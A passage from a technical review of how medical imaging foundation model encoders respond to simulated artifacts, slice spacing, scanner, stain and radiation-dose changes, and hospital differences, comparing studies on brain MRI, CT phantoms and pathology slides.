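NeuroVFM's results show a different kind of change, in which CKA stayed high under several artifacts but the corrupted scans formed their own groups on UMAP plots. An offset shared by all the corrupted scans would produce this pattern.

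### Effects on segmentation and other tasks

Mielcarz and colleagues also ran the corrupted scans through TumorSynth, a separate model that outlines 17 kinds of healthy tissue and the tumour. They used the Dice score to compare its outlines on each corrupted scan with its outlines on the original. Dice is twice the overlap of two regions divided by their combined size, so identical outlines score 1. Ghosting reduced agreement the most. The average Dice fell from 0.79 at the mildest setting to 0.69 at the strongest, and in some scans TumorSynth marked ghosts outside the head as tissue. Noise had the next largest effect, followed by spikes.

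This order only partly matches the encoder results. Ghosting strongly changed the embeddings of BrainFM and BrainIAC but had little effect on the other three encoders. Spikes greatly changed several encoders' embeddings but affected TumorSynth only moderately. The comparison is also indirect because TumorSynth uses none of the five encoders. Its errors therefore cannot show whether a drop in CKA predicts that a tool built on one of them will fail. The Dice scores compare TumorSynth's outlines with its outlines on the original scans, which may be wrong, so they measure consistency rather than accuracy.

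A more direct test is to train heads on the frozen encoders and then corrupt the test scans. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Frozen Brain MRI Foundation Model Representations Generalize Across Clinical Tasks*, using gamma correction, Gibbs ringing and bias fields. On uncorrupted scans, their own encoder, BrainDINO, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.69 when classifying people as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease. The area fell to 0.63 at *γ* = 2 but was 0.70 under strong Gibbs ringing and 0.71 under a strong bias field.

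The same encoder behaved differently on other tasks. When it estimated a person's age from the scan, its average error rose from 5.5 to 7.6 years at *γ* = 2, and strong ringing and bias fields also increased the error noticeably. When it outlined tumours, the bias field made almost no difference, but Gibbs ringing made the results much worse. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the fine detail needed to find a boundary.

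The two studies' results for BrainIAC seem to conflict. Its CKA was close to zero under Gibbs ringing, but its area under the curve for the Alzheimer's task was 0.59 with and without ringing. The studies measure the strength of ringing on different scales, and they may have prepared the scans differently. BrainIAC also had little accuracy to lose, since 0.59 is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

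### Changing the slice spacing

Assefa and colleagues resampled each CT scan to slices 1, 3 and 5 mm apart, keeping the pixel spacing within each slice at 1 mm. A lesion 4 mm across appears in about four slices at 1 mm spacing, but at 5 mm it may show only faintly in one or two. They resampled the MRI scans to slices 2, 4 and 6 mm apart, keeping each scan's original pixel spacing within the slice. The five test sets ranged from 69 kidney CT scans to 1,000 abdominal ones.

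The table shows some of the results for 131 MRI scans from the TotalSegmentator-MR collection. The semantic transfer probes predicted which anatomical structures a scan contained, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

| Encoder | Cosine drift | CKA | Semantic transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiM | 0.0001 | 0.9994 | 56.4% |
| GL-MAE | 0.0004 | 0.9995 | 58.7% |
| VoCo | 0.001 | 0.959 | 71.1% |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.005 | 0.975 | 72.6% |
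| 3DINO, class token | 0.060 | 0.924 | 74.6% |
| Med3DINO-SA, class token | 0.057 | 0.942 | 80.6% |
| Med3DINO-SA, patch average | 0.017 | 0.992 | 83.5% |

On this dataset, MiM had the lowest drift in the study and GL-MAE had the highest CKA, but they ranked 14th and 13th for transfer among the 16 combinations of encoder and embedding. The class token of Med3DINO-SA drifted several hundred times as far as MiM's embedding, but its transfer was 24 percentage points higher. The measures do not always conflict, since the patch average of Med3DINO-SA had both a high CKA and the best transfer.

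The transfer score includes no baseline at an unchanged spacing, so it cannot show whether MiM's embedding held the information before the spacing changed. In another test from the same study, Assefa and colleagues trained a probe to name the organ in a small crop from only two CT and two MRI examples of each organ. The probe's accuracy was 19% with MiM's embeddings and 49% with the class token of Med3DINO-SA, compared with about 8% for guessing among the 12 organs. This test involved no deliberate change of spacing, so MiM's embedding probably holds little usable information about organs at any spacing.

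Transfer scores are of little use for ranking the encoders on two of the datasets. On heart CT, every encoder scored between 50% and 56%. On the kidney scans, where the probes predicted whether a cyst was present, most encoders scored below 50%.

### Three encoders that differ only in voxel geometry

Assefa and colleagues also trained three versions of an encoder called Med3DINO to test whether how voxel spacing is handled during pretraining affects robustness. All three used the same 62,638 volumes, architecture, training objective and number of training steps, and differed only in the geometry of the training images.

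- **Med3DINO-ISO** (isotropic) resampled every volume to cubic voxels 1.5 mm wide and then cut out crops as a fraction of the grid.
- **Med3DINO-REL** (voxel-relative) kept each volume's original spacing and also cut out crops as a fraction of the grid.
- **Med3DINO-SA** (spacing-aware) kept the original spacing but set the height of each crop in millimetres. It also avoided tilting scans whose voxels were much longer in one direction than in another.

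REL and SA crops can contain very different amounts of anatomy. Nearly all the training volumes covered between 103 and 1,005 mm along the slice axis. REL's small crops took 20% to 50% of the slices, which is 21 to 52 mm of a 103 mm volume and 201 to 503 mm of a 1,005 mm volume. One REL crop might show part of a kidney and another most of the trunk. SA's small crops covered 40 to 100 mm regardless of the volume's length.

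If SA transfers better than REL, the cause must be the geometry or chance, because nothing else differs. Comparing two public encoders doesn't allow that conclusion. 3DINO and MiM, for instance, differ in training data, architecture and objective, any of which could explain the gap between them. A benefit from one of these differences could also hide harm from another.

The next table compares SA with REL on the same scans, using class tokens. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, adjusted because the study compared three pairs of encoders.

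| Dataset | Encoder with lower drift | SA's transfer minus REL's, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AbdomenAtlas (abdominal CT) | REL | +3.7 (2.2 to 5.2) |
| KiTS23 (kidney CT) | REL | +11.4 (6.6 to 16.2) |
| TotalSegmentator-MR | no clear difference | +4.2 (3.3 to 5.2) |
| ImageCAS (heart CT) | REL | −1.3 (−2.6 to −0.02) |
| JHU-Stroke (brain MRI) | REL | −1.7 (−4.4 to 1.0) |

Setting crop height in millimetres generally made the embeddings change more when the spacing changed. It still improved transfer on the first three datasets, where the probes predicted whether a structure or cyst was present, but not on ImageCAS or JHU-Stroke, where the probes predicted the size of a marked region. The type of label or the part of the body may explain the difference.

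The large gain on KiTS23 is weak evidence because it rests on 69 scans and REL's transfer there was worse than chance. The gain also shrank to 2.9 points, with an interval that included zero, when Assefa and colleagues replaced logistic regression with a classifier that assigns each scan to the nearest class average. The gains on AbdomenAtlas and TotalSegmentator-MR were clear with both classifiers.

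Some of the study's figures are also inconsistent. On JHU-Stroke, SA is 4.6 points ahead of REL in the average scores but 1.7 points behind in the paired comparison. On AbdomenAtlas, REL's lead over ISO in CKA is 0.11 in the averages and 0.02 in the paired comparison. The paired estimates refer to their own cohorts and runs, so the results seem to depend on evaluation details more than the intervals suggest. The transfer gains on AbdomenAtlas and TotalSegmentator-MR are nearly the same in both sets of figures.

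The effect of chance in pretraining is harder to rule out, because the study compares only one trained encoder for each geometry. The confidence intervals reflect the choice of scans and data splits, but not how much a second SA encoder might differ from the first. Repeating the training would take another eight days on 64 GPUs for each encoder. The comparison also can't show whether crop height or rotation helped, because SA differs from REL in both.

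### When the image has lost the information

An embedding may change because an artifact destroyed information that no encoder could have kept, but not every artifact does this. Gamma correction is reversible, since raising each brightness to the power 1/*γ* restores the original. A bias field is reversible wherever it stays above zero, which is everywhere except the extreme corners at the strongest setting. An ideal encoder could therefore give the same embedding with or without either artifact. Bias fields lowered CKA in all five encoders that Mielcarz and colleagues tested, and this is a weakness of the encoders rather than a loss of information.

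Noise, Gibbs ringing and wider slice spacing permanently remove detail. If a small lesion is no longer visible after resampling, the scan's embedding should change. If the embedding stays the same, the encoder probably missed the lesion in the original scan.

When a probe fails on corrupted scans, training a second probe on the embeddings of those scans helps to show why. If the new probe is accurate on corrupted scans from other patients, the embeddings still contain the information, and the old probe failed because they had shifted. If the new probe also fails, either the images or the embeddings have lost the information. Having a radiologist read the corrupted scans, or training a network on them from scratch, can then show whether the images still contain it.

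### Choosing the severity

Mielcarz and colleagues chose their settings by looking at the images, and they warn that the levels aren't calibrated grades of clinical quality. The third level of noise may be much more harmful than the third level of blur. Comparing encoders under the same artifact is still fair, but the study can't show which artifact is most dangerous in practice. The first four noise settings rise only from 0.07 to 0.10, so the results also don't show how the encoders respond to light noise.

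For *MedQ-Deg* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about medical images, three board-certified radiologists viewed each type of corruption over a continuous range of strengths. They marked the point up to which diagnostic features stayed intact and the point at which diagnosis became difficult but still possible. An encoder failure before the first point matters to a hospital because a radiologist could still use the scan.

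Setting severity levels with image-similarity measures takes fewer resources. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) used these measures to calibrate six corruptions of everyday photographs before testing any model. At the highest level, the corruptions were still often harsher than those from an existing benchmark. *CT-DegradBench* (2026) reports how closely several standard quality measures follow the severity of CT degradations. This can help in choosing a measure, but none of these measures shows whether a lesion is still visible.

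Both encoder studies apply one change at a time. This makes it clear which change moved an embedding, but real scans often have several artifacts, and their effects may not simply add up. For example, tissue with a brightness of 0.5 and noise of 0.07 has a signal about seven times the noise. If a bias field dims that tissue to 65% of its brightness before the noise is added, the signal is less than five times the noise. An encoder could handle each artifact alone and fail when they occur together. *CT-DegradBench* therefore includes mixtures as well as single degradations, and *ROI-SSIM guided framework for 3D knee MRI reconstruction under artifact degradation* allows several artifacts in the same simulated scan.

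### Differences from a real scanner

Some of the simulated changes have no direct counterpart in a scanner. Mielcarz and colleagues describe gamma correction as a controlled change of contrast, not a model of any MRI setting. They simulate ghosting by weakening k-space lines at regular intervals, without simulating head movement during the scan. The knee MRI framework simulates motion somewhat more realistically by shifting the phase of 10% to 20% of the lines, which is how movement disturbs the signal.

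The k-space in these simulations also differs from what a scanner records. A stored MRI image usually contains only the magnitude of the signal, so the k-space computed from it is symmetric and half of it is redundant. *Subtle Data Crimes* (2021) applied common processing steps to raw MRI data and found that methods for reconstructing images then appeared to work better than they should. The review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) concludes that models trained on synthetic data need testing on raw k-space from real scans. These findings concern reconstruction rather than encoders, but they are a reason to repeat at least some artifact tests on raw data.

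The order of processing may also matter. In a hospital, an artifact is present before any software removes the skull from the scan. Bright fat in the scalp can cause strong ghosts and ripples, and the artifact may make the software cut away part of the brain. A simulation that starts from scans with the skull already removed misses both effects. It may also miss whole groups of artifacts. *Radon-Guided Wavelet-Domain Attention U-Net for Periodic Artifact Suppression in Brain MRI* lists magnetic field distortions, which are common near metal implants, as one of four main groups, but none of the seven simulated artifacts is in that group.

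The starting scans, from BraTS-Africa, were already noisier than those in the Western BraTS collection and had more voxels affected by artifacts. The experiments therefore measure the effect of additional damage. This is useful for hospitals with similar equipment, but the same settings might affect cleaner scans differently.

Resampling only approximates a scan with thick slices. A scanner collects signal from the whole depth of a thick slice, which usually reduces noise, whereas software interpolates between existing voxels. *Towards Voxel Spacing Consistency for Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that linear interpolation can leave breaks in structures from one slice to the next. Few of the MRI scans available to Assefa and colleagues had nearly cubic voxels, so they began with scans whose slices were already up to three times as far apart as the voxels within a slice. Resampling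 such a scan to 2 mm may add slices without adding any detail.

Assefa and colleagues checked whether these choices affected their comparison of the three Med3DINO encoders. They repeated 54 comparisons across different datasets, measures, spacings and random seeds. The best encoder stayed the same in 51 of them when they skipped the smoothing that normally precedes resampling, in 48 when each new voxel took the value of its nearest neighbour, and in 46 when they cropped every scan to the same physical size. The ranking therefore depends somewhat, but not heavily, on how the software prepares the scans.

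They also measured transfer between scans whose original slice spacing differed. With the class token of Med3DINO-SA, transfer was 71% on AbdomenAtlas and 67% on TotalSegmentator-MR. Between resampled versions, it was 81% on both datasets. This suggests that real differences in acquisition can be harder to handle than simulated ones. But the groups of scans also contained different patients and probably came from different equipment, so spacing alone may not account for the gap.

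Real scans can help check simulated motion. The MR-ART collection contains brain scans of the same people lying still and moving on instruction. Avci and colleagues used 148 of its volumes to test an artifact detector built with their MRI encoder. The detector separated clean from affected scans with an area under the ROC curve of 0.983, and its responses generally grew as they increased simulated motion, ghosting, ringing, noise and bias fields. Comparing an encoder's CKA between the still and moving scans with its CKA under simulated ghosting would show how closely the simulated artifact matches the effect of real movement.

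## Tests with the same patient, tissue or phantom on several scanners

Scanning one subject on several devices comes closest to an ideal test of scanner effects, in which only the machine would change. Each subject is compared with itself, so differences in age or disease between groups of patients cannot explain the result. The images also reflect everything a real scanner does, including colour processing and compression that a simulation might leave out.

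How well a study can isolate the scanner's effect depends on what it scans. A glass slide does not move and can go through any number of scanners. A person can have many MRI scans but never lies in exactly the same position twice, and repeated CT would add radiation. A phantom can be scanned at any dose but contains only the lesions its makers built into it.

### Breast cancer slides on five scanners

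In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast cancer slides, each from a different patient at one Stockholm hospital, on five devices. Two were Hamamatsu scanners of the same model, which served as a control because their images should be nearly identical. The others were a Philips scanner and two Grundium models, one of which magnifies 20 times instead of 40.

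The researchers cut every image into tiles at the same resolution and passed the tiles through 14 frozen encoders. Thirteen were trained on pathology images, and the other, a ResNet-50, was trained on everyday photographs. The researchers then averaged each slide's tile embeddings into one embedding.

For each slide, Thiringer and colleagues then found the nearest embedding among the 384 from another scanner. Guessing would pick the same slide 0.3% of the time. Between the Philips scanner and the 20× Grundium, CONCHv1.5 matched 81.8% of slides correctly and Phikon-v2 only 25.8%. Every encoder matched almost all slides correctly between the two Hamamatsu devices, so random noise in the procedure cannot explain the poor matches between different models of scanner.

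The ResNet-50 had the lowest cosine drift of the encoders but ranked near the bottom at matching slides. It also placed different patients closer together than any other encoder did. Its low drift came from this compressed embedding space rather than from robustness to scanner changes.

Virchow showed the opposite pattern. On UMAP plots, its embeddings separated even the two Hamamatsu devices, and the gap was wider for whole slides than for single tiles. Averaging over tiles may explain the wider gap, because it cancels random differences between tiles but keeps any offset they share. Virchow still matched slides between those two devices almost perfectly, so the offset must have been small compared with the differences between patients.

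Thiringer and colleagues tested whether the scanner changed predictions. They trained classifiers on breast cancer slides from 825 patients in the public TCGA collection to predict tumour grade and three routine markers, the hormone receptors ER and PR and the protein HER2. The area under the ROC curve was broadly similar across scanners, although with most encoders the classifiers predicted grade less well on images from the 20× Grundium.

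Individual predictions changed more. The study measured agreement between scanners with Fleiss' kappa:

*κ* = (*P* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*)

Here *P* is the average share of slides that get the same prediction on two scanners, and *Pₑ* is the share expected by chance. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on ER. About 9% of the patients with a known HER2 status were positive. If a classifier also labelled 9% of slides positive and had a kappa of 0.4, its predictions would match on 90% of slides across two scanners. But fewer than half of the slides it labelled positive on one scanner would also be positive on the other.

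The ResNet-50 had fairly high agreement on HER2 despite its low accuracy. Thiringer and colleagues suggest that it mostly predicted the majority class. This explanation is incomplete, because kappa already subtracts the agreement that such predictions would produce by chance. The classifier may have relied on a stable tissue feature that has little to do with HER2.

Predicted probabilities also shifted systematically between most pairs of scanners. A hospital that used one cut-off for every scanner would therefore label a different share of the same patients positive depending on the scanner.

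CONCH and CONCHv1.5 were the most consistent encoders overall. Both were trained on pathology images paired with captions, and Thiringer and colleagues think the variety of those images helped. CONCHv1.5 started from the weights of UNI, which had some of the highest drift in the study, and this supports the idea that the later training mattered. But that training changed both the images and the task, so it is unclear which change reduced the drift.

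Newer and larger encoders were not reliably better. CTransPath, a small model from 2022, was often more consistent than the UNI and H-Optimus models. H0-mini, a small encoder trained to imitate H-Optimus-0, gave more consistent predictions than H-Optimus-0, though H0-mini's probabilities still shifted between scanners. The most consistent encoders were not the most accurate, but the differences in accuracy were small compared with their uncertainty.

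### Matching small regions of tissue

Averages over whole slides can hide local changes. They can also vary because tissue-detection software may select slightly different tiles on each scan. *SCORPION* (2025) avoids this mismatch by aligning the images first. Its dataset contains 480 regions from 48 slides, with each region imaged on five scanners, giving 2,400 patches.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) used these patches for a harder retrieval test. The encoder had to find the same tissue imaged on another scanner among candidates that included neighbouring tissue and images from the original scanner. Neighbouring patches look almost identical, so even a modest scanner effect can lower the right match's rank. Before fine-tuning, the encoder had a mean average precision of about 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Matching was good only in its last few layers, so embeddings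 from earlier layers would have been more sensitive to the scanner.

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, also found scanner bias in a separate multi-scanner dataset. Matched scans can help correct this bias as well as measure it. For example, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) trains encoders on matched tiles, and *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) uses regions within a slide to correct frozen embeddings.

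### Changing the stain as well as the scanner

Stains are harder to compare than scanners because each tissue section normally receives only one stain. Ochi, Komura and colleagues (2024) therefore used neighbouring sections to build PLISM, the dataset described in *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models*. Each slide holds small samples of 46 human tissues. The team stained 13 slides in different ways, scanned each on seven scanners, aligned the resulting 91 images and divided them into patches. This gave 3,417 locations with 91 versions of each. A separate part of the dataset contains photographs taken through a microscope with six smartphones.

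All 13 stains use haematoxylin and eosin, the standard purple and pink dyes. Ochi and colleagues started with 64 staining conditions. For each of six kinds of haematoxylin, they chose the two conditions in which the dyes' colours were most and least similar. They then added their laboratory's routine stain.

This selection makes the stains vary more than they would across a typical group of hospitals. Two of the conditions left the tissue in haematoxylin for about 24 hours, which is impractical in a clinic. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology models* (2026) excluded both conditions before using PLISM to measure realistic stain colours for simulations.

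Li and colleagues compared seven encoders on PLISM in their report on HERO. A higher cosine similarity means less drift. The other columns show how often the matching tile was among the ten nearest when the scanner, the stain or both changed.

| Encoder | Cosine similarity | Scanner changed | Stain changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERO | 0.93 | 79% | 42% | 28% |
| Virchow2 | 0.78 | 61% | 31% | 16% |
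| H-Optimus-0 | 0.69 | 74% | 33% | 17% |
| UNI2-h | 0.59 | 50% | 19% | 5% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.57 | 59% | 12% | 5% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.56 | 6% | 3% | 0.3% |
| UNI | 0.55 | 53% | 17% | 5% |

UNI and Phikon-v2 had almost the same cosine similarity, but UNI found the right tile across scanners about eight times as often. Phikon-v2 was also the worst at matching slides in the Stockholm study, which used different tissue and mostly different scanners. Virchow2 was among the better encoders on PLISM but among the weakest in the Stockholm study. HERO did best on every measure, but its developers tested it themselves and took the other encoders' results from a public leaderboard.

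Every encoder did worse when the stain changed than when the scanner changed. Part of this gap probably comes from differences in the tissue, because PLISM's stains are on neighbouring sections, although Li and colleagues describe the test as restaining the same section. Ochi and colleagues report a median alignment error of 43 micrometres between neighbouring sections, and their patches are about 113 micrometres wide. Images of the same section taken with a scanner and a smartphone aligned to within about 1 micrometre. Comparing two neighbouring sections with the same stain would show how much the tissue alone lowers retrieval, but PLISM has only one section per stain.

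For some encoders, each scanner may add nearly the same offset to every tile's embedding. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* plots H-Optimus-0 embeddings for one PLISM stain and finds that the cloud of points keeps a similar shape on every scanner, which suggests such an offset. However, a plot shows only a few directions of the embedding, so it could miss changes that differ from tile to tile.

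### Diagnosing sarcomas after a change of scanner

In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the scanner at the training stage, whereas the Stockholm study changed it at the testing stage. They used eight cases of each of 14 diagnoses, all sarcomas or tumours that resemble them. One hospital stained all the slides, and the researchers scanned them on Aperio, Hamamatsu and 3DHistech devices.

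Each model had three classifiers, each trained on images of the same tissue from a different scanner and tested on the same 280 Aperio slides. Accuracy fell noticeably for CONCH-v1.5, Virchow, PRISM and a ResNet50 network when the training images came from Hamamatsu or 3DHistech scanners, but it stayed high for TITAN and UNI-v2 whichever scanner was used for training.

The losses may have occurred because the training and test scanners differed, or because the Hamamatsu and 3DHistech images were less useful for training. Testing the Hamamatsu classifier on other Hamamatsu slides would distinguish between these explanations. The size of the losses is also uncertain, since each classifier learned from only about 112 slides. At least 91 of the training cases came from the same collection as the test slides, so the comparison is valid only if no case is in both sets.

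The result for CONCH-v1.5 seems to conflict with the Stockholm study, where it was among the most consistent encoders. But the tile encoder itself may not have caused the loss, because TITAN builds its slide embeddings from CONCH-v1.5 tile embeddings and stayed reliable. Chai and colleagues gave TITAN tiles 512 pixels wide and used logistic regression on its slide embeddings. For CONCH-v1.5, they used tiles 224 pixels wide and trained a network that also had to learn how much weight to give each tile. The smaller tiles or this extra training may be responsible instead.

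An embedding can carry a clear scanner signal without much harm to a particular task, and UNI-v2 is an example. For a second set of slides, Chai and colleagues cut 30 neighbouring sections from one case of each diagnosis, sent them to 30 hospitals for routine staining and scanned the stained slides on all three scanners. On a two-dimensional map, UNI-v2's embeddings grouped by diagnosis, and within each diagnosis they split into three groups that matched the scanners. TITAN's embeddings showed little separation by scanner.

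Neither encoder's embeddings grouped by the hospital that did the staining. This differs from the PLISM results, probably because PLISM includes extreme stains and requires an exact match between small pieces of tissue. The map is also a weaker test than retrieval, and for UNI-v2 it used only three tiles per slide.

Staining may still affect diagnosis. Chai and colleagues applied classifiers trained on one hospital's slides to 813 slides from many institutions, all scanned on Aperio devices. Average accuracy per diagnosis fell from 93% to 87% with TITAN, from 94% to 84% with UNI-v2 and from 91% to 74% with CONCH-v1.5. The new slides came from different patients, so harder cases may account for some of the fall. But an encoder that stays accurate on a new scanner may still fail on slides from a new laboratory. The Stockholm study and the three-scanner sarcoma test could not detect this because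 each used slides prepared by a single hospital.

### Travelling volunteers

In MRI, the closest equivalent of rescanning a slide is a travelling-heads study, in which the same volunteers are scanned on several machines. *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation* (Warrington, Torchi and colleagues, 2025) presents one called ON-Harmony. In it, 20 healthy volunteers were each scanned on six 3 tesla machines from three manufacturers, with five types of MRI per session. About half also had five repeat scans on one machine.

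The repeats make it possible to separate four sources of variation. For one number *z* in the embedding of person *p* on scanner *s* in repeat *r*, one can write

*zₚₛᵣ* = *aₚ* + *bₛ* + *cₚₛ* + *eₚₛᵣ*

The term *a* is the person's own level, and *b* is an offset that the scanner adds for everyone. The term *c* is a scanner effect that differs between people, and *e* is the noise between repeat scans. Subtracting each scanner's mean removes *b* but not *c*.

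Without repeats, *c* and *e* can't be separated. Suppose their combined variance is 0.30. If the repeats give a noise variance of 0.28, the scanners do little beyond adding a shared offset. If the noise variance is only 0.05, most of the combined variance is a real scanner effect that subtracting a mean would not remove.

Between visits to two scanners, a volunteer gets up, lies down in a new position and may wait days or weeks. Repeat scans on a single scanner must include the same changes. If the volunteer stays in the machine between repeats, a researcher might mistake the effects of these changes for differences between the scanners.

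*Repeatability and reproducibility of brain age estimates in multiple sclerosis* tested three models that estimate a person's age from an MRI scan. Patients with multiple sclerosis had two scans on each of three machines, one made by GE and two by Siemens. The study calculated the intraclass correlation of the difference between estimated and actual age. It shows how much consistency can differ between repeat scans on one machine and scans on different machines.

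| Model | Repeat scans on one machine | Different machines |
|---|---|---|
| brainageR | 0.99 | above 0.93 for every pair |
| MIDI-model | above 0.94 | 0.88 to above 0.91 |
| DeepBrainNet | above 0.98 | 0.97 between the Siemens machines, 0.61 and 0.63 between GE and Siemens |

DeepBrainNet was highly repeatable on each machine but much less reliable between manufacturers. The low scores between machines already exclude any offset shared by all patients, so subtracting a constant would not raise them. These models predict age and are not general-purpose encoders, but the same pattern could occur in an embedding. *Site effects persist in MRI foundation models* (Navarro, Aja-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) reports that site effects remain in the embeddings of BrainIAC, the encoder most sensitive to simulated artifacts.

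Recognising the same person on another scanner is an easy test with so few volunteers. *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures* (2026) used simple measures of image similarity, without a pretrained encoder, to compare scans of nine adults from a GE and a Siemens machine. These measures separated pairs from the same person from pairs of different people with an area under the ROC curve above 0.986. An encoder that recognises all 20 ON-Harmony volunteers may therefore do no better than a direct comparison of the images. Running the test on the images first gives a useful negative control.

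Scans of healthy volunteers also cannot show whether a model can still detect signs of disease after a change of scanner. The multiple sclerosis study is valuable because it includes patients, although its age estimates do not directly test whether a model can still detect lesions.

### A CT phantom at five radiation doses

Researchers can sometimes obtain matched CT images of patients without a second scan. Martín Asiain and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Meyer and colleagues used a scanner with two X-ray tubes running at different currents. They mixed the two signals in different proportions to produce seven dose levels from a single scan. Only 11% of the handcrafted image features stayed consistent across all the dose and reconstruction settings. The study used one scanner and had no repeat scans. Phantoms are easier than patients to scan repeatedly and on several scanners.

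Martín Asiain and colleagues used a liver phantom 3D-printed with iodine ink, which imitates how tissue absorbs X-rays. It contains two regions of normal tissue, two cysts, a haemangioma (a benign tumour of blood vessels) and a metastasis. Eight institutions scanned it, varying the dose from 1 to 14 mGy by changing the tube current. The low-dose scans were therefore real, whereas many earlier studies simulated them by adding artificial noise to normal-dose scans.

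The researchers compared four ways to turn each region into numbers. One was PyRadiomics, which calculates 86 predefined measures of brightness and texture. The others were a small neural network trained on 60 CT scans, the SwinUNETR encoder pretrained on 5,050, and the foundation model CT-FM pretrained on 148,000. For each method, they trained classifiers to recognise the four tissue types at one dose and tested them at the others. They also trained a classifier to predict the dose, a task where guessing would score about 20%.

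| Features | Average ICC across doses | Tissue accuracy at a new dose | Accuracy when predicting the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRadiomics | 0.84 | fell noticeably | 52% |
| Small network | 0.84 | nearly perfect | 59% |
| SwinUNETR | 0.95 | fell noticeably | 38% |
| CT-FM | 0.93 | nearly perfect | 65% |

Feature stability did not predict which classifiers would stay accurate when the dose changed. SwinUNETR had the most stable features, but its classifiers lost accuracy, especially when trained at 14 mGy and tested at 1 mGy. The small network's features were about as unstable as those from PyRadiomics, yet its classifiers worked at every dose.

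The amount of dose information in the features was no better a guide to how reliably tissues could be classified across doses. Dose was easiest to identify from CT-FM's features and hardest from SwinUNETR's. Martín Asiain and colleagues suggest that CT-FM stores dose and tissue type along different directions in its features, so changes in dose need not affect a tissue classifier. On UMAP plots of SwinUNETR's features, different tissues overlapped at low doses, so even a small change in a region's features could change its predicted class.

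The paper attributes CT-FM's robustness to its large and varied training set. The phantom results give only weak support for this, because the small network did about as well across doses after training on 60 scans. The two models also differ in architecture, training task and number of features.

The phantom makes the tissue task unusually easy. Every classifier was trained and tested on the same six regions of one object, so it could succeed by memorising their appearance. A hospital needs a classifier that recognises a new metastasis in a liver of a different shape. Printing several phantoms with different lesions and keeping some only for testing would come closer to this.

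To test the features on real patients, Martín Asiain and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise organs in 140 CT scans from the CT-ORG collection. Accuracy was 96.5% with CT-FM, 94.1% with the small network, 92.1% with PyRadiomics and 81.8% with SwinUNETR. SwinUNETR, which was the most stable on the phantom, again gave weak results on a task. But CT-ORG does not record radiation doses and has no matched scans, so these figures measure how well the features distinguish organs in varied images, not how the features respond to a change of dose.

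## Pooled hospital data and whether embeddings follow the disease or the hospital

Hospitals rarely image the same patient or slide on several machines, but large collections of ordinary images from many hospitals already exist. Each image has a hospital label and often a disease label. Researchers use these labels to check whether an image's nearest neighbours in the embedding space share its disease or its hospital, or to train a probe that predicts the hospital from the embedding. Both methods require few resources and can cover dozens of hospitals, but neither can fully separate the effects of the machines from those of the patients.

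### The robustness index

In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) introduced the robustness index. For every tissue patch in a dataset, they found the *k* nearest neighbours by cosine distance. They then added up two counts over all patches and divided one by the other:

original index = neighbours with the same disease / neighbours from the same hospital

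A neighbour that shares both the disease and the hospital adds to both counts. A value above 1 means that neighbours share the disease more often than the hospital.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, presented PathoROB, a public benchmark that uses the same name for a different formula. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, write it as

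PathoROB index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same disease from another hospital, and OS is the number with another disease from the same hospital. The formula ignores neighbours that share both or neither, because their closeness doesn't show whether disease or hospital matters more. The score runs from 0 to 1.

The table shows both calculations for a tumour patch from hospital A with ten neighbours.

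| Neighbours | Encoder 1 | Encoder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 4 | 8 |
| Tumour, another hospital (SO) | 3 | 0 |
| Healthy, hospital A (OS) | 2 | 2 |
| Healthy, another hospital | 1 | 0 |
| Original index | 7/6 = 1.17 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| PathoROB index | 3/5 = 0.6 | 0/2 = 0 |

With encoder 2, every neighbour comes from hospital A. The original index is still 0.8 because the eight tumour patches from hospital A raise both counts, but the PathoROB index is 0.

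The original index exceeds 1 exactly when SO is larger than OS, which is also when the PathoROB index exceeds 0.5. Other values can't be converted between the two scales, and papers still use both formulas. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025), for example, uses the original formula with 25 neighbours, while de Jong and colleagues used 50.

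The score that random embeddings would get also varies between datasets. If a dataset has *C* diseases and *M* hospitals, with equally many patches for each combination, random neighbours give a PathoROB index of about

(*M* − 1) / ((*M* − 1) + (*C* − 1))

A useless encoder would score 0.5 on the index with two diseases and two hospitals, but 0.29 with six tissue types and three hospitals. Because such an encoder can get a middling score, the index needs to be reported with a measure of accuracy.

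### Errors that follow the hospital

De Jong and colleagues took their patches from TCGA, a large public collection of cancer slides. As *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out, each site code in TCGA stands for one institution and one cancer type. If the codes were used as hospital labels, each label would therefore cover only one cancer type. De Jong and colleagues instead chose five institutions that had each supplied several of five cancer types, and took 100 patches for each of the 20 combinations of institution and cancer type that existed.

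Of the ten foundation models tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. In this dataset, random neighbours would have given a score of about 1, so nine of the ten models grouped patches by hospital more strongly than by cancer type. The scores probably understate the difference, because the formula also counts patches from the same slide, which always share both labels and so pull the ratio towards 1.

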